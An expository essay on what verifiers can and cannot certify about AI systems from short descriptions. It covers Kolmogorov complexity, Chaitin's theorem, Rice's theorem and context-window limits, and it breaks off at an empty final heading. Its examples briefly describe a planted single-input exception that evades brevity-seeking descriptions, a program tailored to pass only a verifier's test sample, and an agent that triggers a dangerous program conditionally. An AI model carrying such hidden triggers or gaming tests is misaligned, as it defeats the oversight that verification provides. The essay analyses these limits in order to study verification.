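# Verifying AI behaviour from short descriptions: what can be certified and what cannot

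## What does it mean for a short description to match an AI system?

An AI system takes an input, such as a question, an image or a loan application, and returns an output. The engineers who built it usually know how they trained it, but it is harder for them to state briefly what it will do on a given input, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights adjusted during training. Researchers, companies and regulators therefore write short descriptions, such as a few rules that imitate a network, a diagram of the few components that carry out one task, or a document on how a chatbot should behave. These descriptions are useful if they are correct, and computer science has some long-established results on when a machine can check that.

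The best known of these results is that no program can, in general, compute the length of the shortest possible description of a piece of data. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently defined this length in the 1960s. Whether the result also means that no machine can verify a short description of an AI system depends on what "verify" means, and people use the word for at least four different claims.

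### Systems, descriptions and verifiers

Here, a *system* is anything that returns exactly one output for each input. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random counts as a system if we treat the random numbers as part of the input. A *description* is a finite text or program that, read in a fixed way, gives an output for each input. A *record* is a finite list of inputs and the outputs the system gave. A *verifier* is a procedure that accepts or rejects claims about the system, and it is *sound* if it never accepts a false one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects every claim is sound.

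The invented example used throughout is a screening program that approves or refuses applicants based on their answers to 20 yes/no questions. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible answer sheets. The program approves every sheet with at least 12 yes answers except one, which it refuses. The exception might be a bug, an accident of training or something a person planted. The description "Approve if at least 12 answers are yes" is correct for the other 1,048,575 sheets.

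That description is a rule list with a single rule. Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since the late 1980s. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) trained small networks on three medical datasets, then evolved rule lists, through repeated mutation and selection, to reproduce each network's outputs. Every rule has the form IF these conditions hold THEN propose this class, and a default rule covers cases that match no other rule. Several rules can fire at once, so the list needs a convention for resolving conflicts. Theirs is to add up a coefficient for each rule that fires and choose the class with the highest total. Such a convention is an example of what the definition means by a fixed way of reading.

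When the search rewarded accuracy alone, the lists for the breast cancer data averaged between 39 and 73 conditions, depending on how the researchers split the data. Adding a reward for brevity cut the average to between 1.5 and 2.5 conditions, with no loss of accuracy on held-out data of the same kind. The search scored each list on agreement with the network, but the published scores measure agreement with the labels in the medical data, so they don't show how often a list matches the network. On one split of the diabetes data, the network was right 72.6 percent of the time and the short rule list 71.6 percent. Two yes/no classifiers with those scores might disagree on as few as 1 percent of cases, or on as many as 56 percent if they never err on the same case.

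Most extracted rules approximate the network in this way. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) presents an alternative, in which every neuron meets a condition that makes the whole network identical to a logical formula. This requires building or reshaping the network to meet that condition.

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, more often look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that carries out one task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed as much of the model as they could while keeping a task intact, freezing each removed part at its average activity. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.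 Twelve nodes and nine connections were enough to do this "near perfectly". This result covers only that task, on snippets where the choice is between a single and a double quote, and some of the nodes have other roles when the model processes ordinary code. A circuit can still be informative outside its task. Another circuit, for closing nested lists, works by averaging over the whole text, so the researchers correctly predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists.

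Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*) extract circuits from ordinary trained models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, by rewriting a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. They test whether each circuit is sufficient by freezing all the other units and measuring how much of the behaviour survives, and whether it is necessary by freezing the circuit's own units and measuring how much disappears. Only the sufficiency test bears on matching, since necessity concerns whether the model relies on those units. Both scores are relative to the rewritten model, which only approximates the original, so even a perfect score would not account for the difference between the two models.

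Behaviour specifications start out as prose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's published document on model behaviour "an interface, not an implementation". The document describes the behaviour OpenAI is aiming for, usually up to three months ahead of its models, and OpenAI does not claim that the models already meet it. It becomes a description in the sense used here only when somebody claims, precisely enough to test, that a given model behaves that way. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) point out in *Executable Governance for AI* that people likewise have to convert most AI policy into executable rules before software can evaluate or enforce it.

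*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) shows how to convert a written policy into formal rules, using a car's voice assistant as the example. One sentence of the policy requires the assistant, when it turns on the air conditioning, to close all windows that are open more than 20 percent. A language model compiles this sentence into a short formal rule: read the window positions, pick out every value above 20, and issue a closing command for each. If the windows are at 25, 100, 0 and 10 percent, the rule requires exactly two commands, and simple code can check whether the assistant issued them. Code can only partly check other clauses. It can confirm that the assistant asked the driver a question and got a yes, but the transcript doesn't settle whether the assistant should have asked, and Bouchekir and colleagues leave that to another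 language model's judgement.

If a description has no fixed reading, the verdict depends on who is judging. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned each statement of several published specifications into 20 test prompts and had language models judge the replies. One OpenAI statement asks a model to help prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice and a disclaimer. The judges marked replies as violations because they explained how to perform CPR, which would have prevented the harm. Ahmed and colleagues attributed the low scores to the statement's wording. Someone must remove that ambiguity before a verifier in the strict sense can begin.

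### How long is a description?

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts, on a fixed universal machine (one that can run any program, suitably encoded). A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program, while a million coin flips almost certainly have none much shorter than the flips themselves.

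We can apply this to a system by listing its outputs in a fixed order and treating the list as one long string. For a system with n yes/no inputs and a yes/no output, that string has 2^n bits. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, observe that a small circuit of logic gates which computes the same function is a compressed form of the string, and that it can produce any single entry without unpacking the rest. Descriptions of AI systems also let a reader work out one output at a time, which is useful because readers don't want the whole table at once.

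K depends on the machine, but only up to a constant. Take two universal machines, U and V. Since U can run anything, there is an interpreter for V that runs on U; let its length be c bits. Put the interpreter in front of the shortest V-program for x, and the result is a U-program for x. (Programs here mark their own end, so U can tell where one part stops and the next starts.) Hence K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c. Swapping the machines gives a bound in the other direction, and together they yield

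|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ C,

where C, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, stress in their statement of the theorem, depends on the two machines and not on x. For a string of several billion bits, a constant of a few thousand is negligible. For a program of a few hundred bits it can swamp the quantity of interest. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, give this as one reason why their field, which studies statistical models in terms of K, is more theoretical than practical. The other reason they give is that K is not computable.

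The screening program's full table takes 1,048,576 bits, one per sheet. Suppose a program for the twelve-yes rule takes 400 bits, about fifty characters of text, though the number would depend on the programming language. Identifying one exception among the 2^20 sheets takes another 20 bits, so the rule with its exception takes about 420 bits.

A neural network's code and weights are already a description that gives the right output on every input, so their known length is an upper bound on K. Eight billion weights at 16 bits each take up 16 gigabytes. The true minimum is certainly lower. *ZipServ* (2026) examined several large language models in the common BF16 number format, which uses 8 of each weight's 16 bits for an exponent. The exponents are so unevenly distributed that each carries only about 2.6 bits of information, which allows exact compression by a factor of about 1.5. The method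 in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) exploits the same redundancy. Much of this saving comes from the number format, however. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) reports that model files whose weights have already been rounded to fewer bits shrink far less, and some do not shrink at all.

Taking a third off the file therefore reveals little about how simple the behaviour is. Finzi and colleagues warn that the size of the stored architecture and weights can greatly overestimate the information in a model, particularly a large one trained on little data, and they prefer to encode the training process that produced the weights. The weights also contain redundancy that file compressors do not detect. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the file but leaves every output the same, apart from rounding. A description of behaviour can omit such details. A finite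 description always exists, but how much shorter than the weights it can be before it becomes wrong remains an open question.

A description that is slightly wrong can still do useful work if something else mends it. A *two-part code* writes data as a description followed by the corrections needed to recover the data exactly. The corrections are the *residue*. In statistics the total length is usually written as

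L(H) − log₂ P(x | H),

the bits needed for the model H plus the bits needed for the data x once H is known. A version with sets is easier to picture. If S is a set of strings that contains x, one can pin down x by describing S and then giving x's position in a list of the members of S. This leads to the inequality in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025),

K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂|S| + O(1),

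where |S| is the number of members and O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on x. Let S be the set of all tables that differ from the twelve-yes rule on exactly one sheet. Describing S takes about 400 bits. It has 2^20 members, so the position takes 20 bits, and the total is again 420.

The exception thus takes 20 bits whether it is in the description or in the residue. Dropping it shortens the total by less than 5 percent and gives a description that is wrong on about one input in a million. Any search that rewards brevity will tend to drop it. Kodavanti and colleagues consider this a merit because it discourages elaborate rules for outliers that are mostly noise. That is reasonable for medical data, but if somebody planted the odd sheet, it may be the only input anyone needed to know about.

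### Four claims a verifier might certify

Someone who offers the twelve-yes rule as a description of the screening program may be claiming only a *record match*, meaning that the rule agrees with the program on a given record, say 1,000 past applications. The verifier runs the rule on each recorded input and compares the result with the program's recorded output. The only obstacle is running time, which a step limit bounds. The claim is easy to check but weak, since it covers nothing outside the record. Finding a short description that fits a record is a separate problem, which a verifier who already has the description can skip. Goldberg and colleagues study the computational problem of deciding whether any circuit below a given size fits a set of input-output pairs.

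A *full match* means agreement on every input. With 20 questions, an ordinary computer can check this by trying all the sheets; the 400-bit rule fails and the 420-bit version passes. This becomes impractical as questions are added, because each one doubles the number of sheets. At 300 questions, there are more sheets than atoms in the observable universe. Systems that accept inputs of unlimited length raise a further difficulty related to the halting problem, which is that no general method can decide whether a program will ever stop.

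An *approximate match* allows some errors, as long as the *mismatch rate* is below a stated level. This rate is the probability that the description and the system disagree on an input drawn from a stated distribution. Goldberg and colleagues give the corresponding standard in learning theory, "probably approximately correct" learning, which requires the learner to produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis that agrees with the target on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs. The obstacle here is statistical, because a sample can bound the mismatch rate but cannot exclude rare mismatches, and the bound holds only for the distribution the sample was drawn from. The twelve-yes rule has a mismatch rate of about one in a million if all sheets are equally likely, but the same rule and program have a rate of 10 percent if a tenth of applicants learn of the odd sheet and submit it.

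All of these claims compare outputs with outputs, so a verifier can test them without knowing whether the description could be shorter. *Completeness*, by contrast, is the claim that what the description leaves out has no further pattern, so that no substantially shorter account exists. Suppose the screening program refused 9,949 passing sheets instead of one. Naming them individually would take about 199,000 bits, and a developer might present the list as patternless noise. But exactly 9,949 passing sheets have yes on the first three questions and no on the next two. If those are the refused sheets, a few dozen bits can replace the whole list, and the completeness claim is false.

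Vereshchagin and Shen make the idea exact with a quantity they call *randomness deficiency*. For data x and a model P that assigns probabilities to strings, it is

d(x | P) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x | P),

where K(x | P) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given P. The first term is the number of bits the model charges for x, and the second is the number x really needs. Take n fair coin tosses as the model. It charges n bits for every string of length n. A typical run of tosses needs about that many, so its deficiency is near zero, whereas a string of n zeros needs hardly any and has a deficiency of nearly n. When the deficiency is close to zero, according to *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, no simple property separates x from most of the other strings that the model allows.

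A verifier can refute a completeness claim by finding a shorter account, as with the 9,949 sheets. Failing to find one does not prove the claim, because the search may have missed it. To prove it, the verifier would need a lower bound on the second term of the formula, which is a Kolmogorov complexity and so cannot be computed in general by any program.

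## Why can no program prove that a description is the shortest one?

Two results limit our ability to prove lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity (K). The first is that K is uncomputable, so no general method finds such bounds. The second is that for any fixed set of axioms, there is a size above which no individual bound has a proof. The two results have short proofs that use the same trick.

### No program computes K

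Suppose a program M could compute K(x) for every string x. We could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order of length, uses M to compute the complexity of each, prints the first one whose complexity is greater than some number n, and halts. The search always succeeds, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer and each prints at most one string.

The second program consists of M, a loop and the number n. M and the loop take the same number of bits, c, whatever n is. For the number itself, Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses a code of 2⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 bits, in which an opening run of zeros shows where the number ends. The whole program therefore takes

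c + 2⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1

bits. Let c be 5,000 and n one million. The number takes 39 bits, so a program of 5,039 bits prints a string that, according to M, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. M is wrong about that string. If c is larger, we choose a larger n, which soon outgrows its own logarithm. So M cannot exist.

This is an exact version of Berry's paradox, which concerns the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". The phrase has 19 syllables, yet it appears to describe that number. In English, one can blame the contradiction on the vagueness of "described". Here a description is a program, which is precisely defined, so the assumption that M exists must be false.

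Giving up exactness does not help much. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, proves that if a program outputs only correct lower bounds on complexity, those bounds never exceed some fixed number, even if the program may stay silent on as many strings as it likes. If they did grow without limit, the program could take M's place in the argument above. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) reproduces a related proof that no program computes complexity correctly even on some chosen infinite set of strings. (Both works use "plain" complexity, in which programs need not mark their own end. It differs from K by at most a small multiple of the logarithm of the string's length, and the arguments carry over.)

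### Upper bounds have certificates

We can still approach K(x) from above. We run the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, so that every program eventually gets as much time as it needs. Whenever a program halts having printed x, we record its length if it is the shortest so far. The recorded length never increases, and it eventually equals K(x) because the shortest program for x halts.

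We cannot tell when that point has been reached, because some shorter programs will still be running, and any of them might yet halt and print x. One of them might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and print a string computed from the first one it finds. Ruling that program out may require a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, which says there is no such number. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* shows that at every stage the estimate is still too high for many strings, so no run is long enough to make it correct for all of them.

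A verifier can confirm that K(x) is at most 420 by running a 420-bit program and comparing its output with x. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that one can always establish an upper bound by exhibiting a program, but in general one cannot certify that the program is the shortest. For the screening program, the twelve-yes rule with its exception certifies that about 420 bits are enough. To prove a lower bound by showing that 380 bits are too few, a verifier would have to account for every program of up to 380 bits, including those that never stop.

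### Chaitin's theorem

Uncomputability rules out a general method for proving that a description is the shortest, but it does not by itself rule out proofs for particular descriptions. No program can decide for every program whether it halts, for example, yet mathematicians have proved of many particular programs that they do or don't. In *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity* (1974), Chaitin recalls a programming course at Columbia University in the early 1960s where students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. They knew that failing to find a shorter program after a long search proved nothing, but they never managed even a first sketch of a real proof, for a reason Chaitin later discovered.

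A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a computer to check any proof. A program can therefore list all the theory's theorems by going through every possible text in order of length and keeping the valid proofs. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, proved that every sound theory has a threshold such that it cannot prove "K(x) is greater than n" for any string x when n is above that threshold.

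The proof reuses the earlier search, with theorems in place of M. For a given number n, a program lists the theory's theorems until it finds one stating that some string y has complexity greater than n, then prints y and halts. Suppose the axioms, the proof checker and the search loop together take 10,000 bits. For n = 10,027, encoding n takes another 27 bits, so the program is 10,027 bits long. If it found such a theorem, it would print y, so y's complexity would be at most 10,027 and the theorem would be false. The theory is sound, so it contains no such theorem and the program searches forever. The same holds for every larger n, because the program's length grows only logarithmically with n. The threshold for this theory is near 10,030 bits or lower, since the argument does not show that every true bound below that is provable.

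According to *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016), the theorem holds for any consistent theory that includes a small amount of arithmetic, even if it is unsound, and one can compute a threshold from the theory. Consistency is enough because if a short program for y exists, the theory can verify its run step by step, so also proving a false lower bound would make the theory inconsistent.

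The constant is estimated to be small for the theories mathematicians use. Shen puts it below roughly 100,000 bits for most natural choices of theory and machine. Finzi and colleagues say it is often no more than a few thousand bits, and compare that with the terabytes of information in the largest AI models.

Chaitin later found the exact constant for one case. In a 1996 lecture, *Elegant Lisp Programs*, he called an expression in the programming language Lisp "elegant" if no smaller expression has the same value. He then wrote 410 characters of code, in a version of Lisp extended for the purpose, that wrap around any formal theory written as a Lisp expression. The combined expression calculates its own size by adding 410 to the size of the theory, then searches the theorems for a proof that some expression larger than itself is elegant. If it finds one, it evaluates that expression and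 returns the value. The combined expression would then be smaller than an elegant expression with the same value, which is impossible. So a theory of N characters cannot prove that any expression longer than N + 410 characters is elegant.

Stronger axioms can raise the threshold. Chaitin's 1974 theorem says that n bits of axioms never prove a complexity above n + c, where c does not depend on the axioms, and he also showed that about n bits can be enough to get that far. The right axiom states how many programs of at most n bits eventually halt. Given that number, one can run all these programs until that many have halted, and the rest never will. Every string that none of the halting programs printed has a complexity above n. But somebody would have to know the number, and the length of the proofs grows faster than any computable function of n. One could instead assume the desired bounds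 directly, but that would certify nothing.

Chaitin also treated the complexity of a theory as a measure of its power. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) names van Lambalgen, Fallis and Raatikainen among the critics of this interpretation. The threshold depends on the choice of universal machine, as K itself does, so a low threshold does not show that a theory is weak at mathematics in general. The dispute does not affect the theorem, since the threshold is fixed once the machine and the axioms are chosen.

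### Almost all of these statements are true

A limit on proofs of high complexity would matter little if high complexity were rare. It is the normal case, as a count shows. There are 2^n strings of length n. The number of programs shorter than n − 10 bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−11) = 2^(n−10) − 1,

and each prints at most one string. So fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings can be shortened by more than 10 bits, whatever their length. Shen asks his readers why they should not buy a compression program advertised to shrink every sufficiently long file to 90 percent of its size. The count is the reason: there are not enough short files to go round.

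More than 99.9 percent of million-bit strings have a complexity of at least 999,990, and only a vanishing share fall below 10,030. The statement "K(x) is greater than 10,030" is therefore true of nearly all of them, but the theory in the example cannot prove it for any. Bédard gives a similar illustration with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC's complexity were 5,000 bits, the overwhelming majority of 6,000-bit strings would have a higher complexity, but ZFC could not prove this for any of them.

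Choosing the strings cleverly doesn't help either. Chaitin showed that no program can print an endless list made up only of incompressible strings. Monroe (2026), in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, uses a slightly looser standard, under which a string of length m counts as random if its complexity is at least m minus a fixed multiple of log m. Even by this standard, a fixed sound theory can certify only finitely many strings as random, a result Monroe credits to Chaitin.

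Monroe then asks about a weaker kind of certificate. Suppose a theory S is extended with the axiom that a particular string x is random. Perhaps nobody can prove the axiom, but a second theory B might certify that adding it does little harm. To do so, B must prove that, for every large n, S has a reasonably short proof that the extended theory produces no contradiction in n symbols or fewer. Monroe shows that any fixed sound B can do this for only finitely many true axioms of this kind. If x were not random, the short program that prints it would contradict the new axiom. B's certificate, together with the assumption that S is consistent, therefore amounts to a proof that x is random, and such proofs exist for only finitely many strings. A stronger B may cover more strings, but still finitely many.

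The result concerns only what B can certify, so the short proofs might still exist. Monroe conjectures that they do not, and that for long random strings proof length must grow exponentially with n. This conjecture, called "Kolmogorov Blindness", is unproved.

### What follows for descriptions of AI systems

Chaitin proposed treating a scientific theory as a program that prints the observations made so far, and the shortest such program as the best theory. We can treat a description of an AI system the same way, with the system's table of outputs as the observations.

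Let D be the description, r the residue and x the full table, and let c be the few bits needed to combine the two. Any program that prints r can stand in for r, so

K(x) ≤ |D| + K(r) + c,

where |D| is the length of D. Now suppose a developer proves that no account of the system is more than s bits shorter than D and r together. That says K(x) ≥ |D| + |r| − s, and combining the two lines gives

K(r) ≥ |r| − s − c.

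A proof of completeness therefore also proves that the residue is almost incompressible. Chaitin's theorem implies that no such proof exists when the residue is much longer than the threshold.

Listing the 9,949 passing sheets that the screening program wrongly refused took about 199,000 bits. This is wasteful even if the refusals follow no pattern, because the order of the list carries no information about the program. If we instead number every possible set of 9,949 sheets among the 263,950 with at least 12 yes answers, we can give only the number of the right set, which takes about 61,100 bits. If the developer does this, finds no pattern in the refusals, and claims that nobody could save more than another 1,000 bits, the claim may well be true. But proving it requires a proof that the residue's complexity is about 60,000 bits, six times the threshold in the example, and nobody can prove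 that from those axioms.

If there is a single exception, the residue is only 20 bits and the theorem does not apply. A proof is no easier in practice, because a verifier would have to rule out some 2^420 shorter candidates to show that 420 bits is the minimum for that program. A description may also leave no residue and match the system on every input. If that description is 50,000 bits long, calling it the shortest means claiming that K(x) is at least 50,000, which cannot be proved either.

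The "sophistication" of a string is, roughly, the length of the shortest model in which the string looks like a typical random member. It measures the string's structure and leaves out its noise. Finzi and colleagues also conclude that nobody can prove that a particular string has sophistication above a certain constant, because high sophistication implies high complexity. For an AI system, this means that a developer cannot prove that the residue has no pattern, and a critic cannot prove that the system's behaviour contains more structure than a few thousand bits of rules could hold.

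All of this concerns claims about length. Whether some related limit applies to proving that a system obeys a rule is a separate question.

### Strings drawn at random

The counting argument can justify confidence without a proof. Suppose x records the results of a million coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of getting a string that can be shortened by more than 1,000 bits is below 2^(−1000). In *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013) study what happens if "the complexity of x is at least 999,000" is added as a new axiom. They allow a series of such steps, as long as the error probabilities of the steps add up to no more than a fixed limit ε. The probability that the enlarged theory contains any false statement is then at most ε. The new axiom is almost certainly true, and by Chaitin's theorem the old axioms did not prove it.

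This helps a verifier who generates the string herself. Suppose she uses 20,000 coin tosses to pick 1,000 answer sheets as a test, and worries that the developer, after seeing them, will supply a program that recognises exactly those sheets and behaves well only on them. If a 420-bit program could recognise them, then that program plus 10,000 bits for the order in which she drew the sheets would describe her 20,000 tosses in little more than half their length. The chance that her tosses can be described so briefly is below 2^(−9000), so she can dismiss the possibility for any program of 420 bits or fewer, even one written after the draw. Similarly, if she sends a system a million random bits and later gets them back, she can be nearly certain that it kept close to a million bits somewhere.

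That probability, however, applies only to strings the verifier draws at random, and she did not draw the system's outputs. She cannot infer that a particular program's outputs are incompressible from the fact that most strings are, since every string a short program prints is compressible. Tossing coins afterwards does not help either. Bienvenu and colleagues prove, for the standard axioms of arithmetic, that if a randomised strategy with error budget ε proves some fixed statement with probability greater than ε, then the statement was already provable from the axioms without any coins. In the simplest case, the theory proves that at most a share ε of the possible new axioms are false. If more than that share of them would each lead to the statement, at least one of those must be true, so the statement follows whichever one it is. Going through all the cases can make the proof exponentially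 longer, so random axioms may be useful for shortening proofs, but they do not make any new fixed statement provable.

For a given residue, the statement "The complexity of this residue is greater than 60,000" is either true or false. The verifier has good reason to believe it if her own coin tosses decided which 9,949 sheets the program refuses. If the developer only reports having tossed a coin, she has to take his word for it, because a short program with a secret key can produce refusals that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones.

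## Does uncomputability stop a verifier from certifying that an AI system obeys a rule?

People who check an AI system usually care more about whether it obeys a rule, such as never approving an applicant with fewer than 12 yes answers, than about the length of its shortest description. Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that Chaitin's theorem applies to such rules, although these rules don't involve description length, and that no fixed verifier can certify every case in which a system complies.

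### Hasan's theorem

Hasan encodes a single interaction with an AI system as one string,

x = ⟨z, y, Π⟩,

where z is the input, y the output and Π a formal policy. P(x) is the statement that y satisfies Π on input z. For a self-driving car, z might hold the sensor readings, y a braking command and Π a minimum stopping distance. The verifier is a sound formal theory T whose proofs a computer can list, and it certifies x if T contains a proof of P(x).

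Hasan's "richness" assumption is that compliance is fairly common. More precisely, there is a constant d such that, for infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the strings of length m comply. If d is 10, that is about one string in a thousand. Fewer than 2^(m−d) strings have complexity below m − d, so at least one compliant string of length m has complexity m − d or more. Since this holds for infinitely many m, the complexity of compliant interactions has no upper limit.

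The theorem states that for all sufficiently large n, T proves no statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

The proof reuses Chaitin's search, but the program looks for a proof of this combined statement. As a corollary, Hasan states that no fixed sound verifier can certify all compliant instances whose complexity exceeds any fixed bound, and says this limit does not depend on computational resources.

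### Why the corollary does not follow

The theorem is correct, but it concerns the combined claim "P(x) and K(x) > n". Chaitin had already shown that T cannot prove K(x) > n for large n, so T cannot prove it together with anything else either. Hasan's proof never uses P(x), so it does not show that T cannot prove P(x) when x is complicated. The same proof would work with "x = x" in place of P(x), and T can prove x = x for every x.

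The policy "the output has an even number of bits" satisfies the richness assumption. If we fix the length of the input and the policy, so that everything in x apart from the output takes d bits, then the output has an even number of bits for every second total length m. Every output of that length complies, so at least 2^(m−d) strings do. But a program can count the bits of any output and halt. A theory with a small amount of arithmetic can prove the result of any halting run by writing out its steps, so it proves P(x) for every compliant x. If the output is a million coin tosses, the proof will be long and T will still be unable to prove that the output is complex, but the policy doesn't require the output to be complex.

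The same is true of any policy that a halting program can check from a recorded input and output. If the car's sensor record includes its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, the program can check the stopping distance with a little arithmetic. Random noise in the camera image raises K(x) but doesn't change the arithmetic.

The corollary does hold for policies whose compliant instances cannot all be listed by a program. Suppose T certified every compliant instance with complexity above n. Only finitely many instances have complexity n or less, so adding the compliant ones to T's list would give a program that lists every compliant instance, which is impossible. So for every n, T must miss some compliant instances with complexity above n. This happens because no program can list all the compliant instances, and complexity matters only because finitely many strings fall below any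 given bound.

Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a general version of this point in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. A fixed rulebook that bases every verdict on finite, machine-checkable evidence can certify exactly the members of a set if and only if some procedure eventually accepts every member and never accepts anything else. The evidence for a member can be the number of steps the procedure takes to accept it.

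Hasan's proposed remedy is to attach to each output a proof that it complies, and have a fixed checker examine the proof. But Hasan defined certification in T as the existence of such a proof, so a compliant instance has a proof to attach only if T already certifies it. The remedy therefore works only for instances to which the corollary does not apply. Attached proofs can still save the verifier a great deal of work.

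### Rules about everything a program will do

Undecidability becomes an obstacle when a rule covers an unlimited running time or an unlimited range of inputs. Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One rule forbids a program from ever performing a certain operation. If a program breaks this rule, the gatekeeper can prove it by running the program up to the step where it does so. But no finite run proves that a program complies, since the next step might be the forbidden one. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one, complies if and only if the conjecture is true.

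Another of Pérez-Acle's rules is that a program must eventually answer every request. Watching the program cannot show whether it obeys this rule. A request that has waited a year may still be answered tomorrow, and a thousand answered requests do not guarantee an answer to the next one.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, covers such cases in general. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others do not, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as its length, but it does cover whether a program fully matches a description. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses the theorem to show that no algorithm can recognise all the programs that compute the same function as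 a given one.

The proof starts from the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm D could determine, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. We could then write a program P that takes the text of any program and uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own text. P then runs forever if D outputs yes and halts if D outputs no. When P is given its own text, D's output is wrong, so D cannot exist.

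Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any given program fully matches the twelve-yes rule. For any program M and input w, we can build a new screening program that first runs M on w whenever it receives an answer sheet. If that run ends, the new program applies the twelve-yes rule to the sheet and returns the result. It therefore gives the right answer on every sheet if M halts on w, and never answers if M does not. Deciding whether the new program matches the rule would then decide whether M halts on w, which no algorithm can do in general. The same construction works for any other property that Rice's theorem covers, with a suitable program in place of the twelve-yes rule.

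The verifier in this example cannot finish trying all 1,048,576 possible answer sheets because trying a single one may never end, not because there are too many of them.

Program length sets a different limit from the one Hasan describes. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound rulebook of n bits fails to certify some compliant program of about n bits. This program contains a copy of the rulebook and searches for evidence that would certify the program itself as compliant under that rulebook. If it finds any, it performs the forbidden operation. Because the rulebook is sound, no such evidence exists, so the program searches forever, never performs the operation, and is never certified.

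### What finite weights and step limits change

A single pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always halts. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that if the input has L bits, a verifier can try all 2^L inputs. They describe the problem as decidable but intractable. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this check, because it concerns algorithms that must handle every possible program.

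A chatbot runs its network many times, adding one token (a word or part of a word) to the text each time. Its context window, the stretch of text that the network can read at once, has a fixed size. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, show that what such a system can compute depends heavily on how the surrounding software handles text that does not fit:

| How the software handles long text | Memory available | Can a verifier decide whether the system ever outputs a forbidden word? |
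|---|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a short summary | Constant | Yes, even for prompts of any length |
| Moves the window along the text and adds new tokens at the end | Grows in proportion to the prompt | Yes for any one prompt, but not for all prompts at once |
| Lets the model use external memory or run code | Unlimited | Not in general, even for one prompt |

The last column follows from the memory limits. A system with constant memory has finitely many internal states, and a verifier can work out which ones the system can reach. If memory grows with the prompt, the system still has finitely many states on each prompt, so a verifier can check a single prompt by running the system until it stops or repeats a state. But such a system has enough memory to check whether its prompt is a complete transcript of a program M running until M halts. The system could output the forbidden word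 only when given such a transcript, so to determine whether any prompt triggers the word, a verifier would have to determine whether M halts.

*Position* also criticises earlier claims that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can carry out any computation. Many of these claims depend on a context window or numerical precision that grows with the problem. For example, *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) fixes the number of bits in the model but lets the window grow, and proves that the window length then determines exactly how much memory the system can use. Cui and colleagues regard a model with a longer window as a different model, so they take such results to describe a family of systems rather than a single deployed system.

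Numerical precision makes a similar difference for transformer encoders, which read a whole text and accept or reject it. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines the problem of determining whether a given encoder accepts any text at all. This problem is undecidable for a class of encoders common in theoretical work, even if the number of bits in each calculation grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. It becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length or if the encoder uses a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, though solving it can take a huge amount of computation in the worst case.

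Access to tools brings the halting problem back. Franco and Gershenson describe an agent that uses a computer to run a harmless program p on the user's input and, if p halts, to run a dangerous program. The agent's own decisions are simple and completely known, yet it does something dangerous exactly when p halts on that input. Limiting the context, the size of the values and the running time makes it decidable again whether the agent will do something dangerous, but the problem remains intractable in general.

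A step limit has this effect on any program. Pérez-Acle shows that it makes all the gatekeeper's rules decidable, although a checker that is always right must spend nearly as many steps as the limit allows on some programs. The limit also weakens the rule from "never performs the forbidden operation" to, for example, "does not perform it in the first million steps". The weaker rule is enough if something reliably stops the program after a million steps.

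### Two results about general AI

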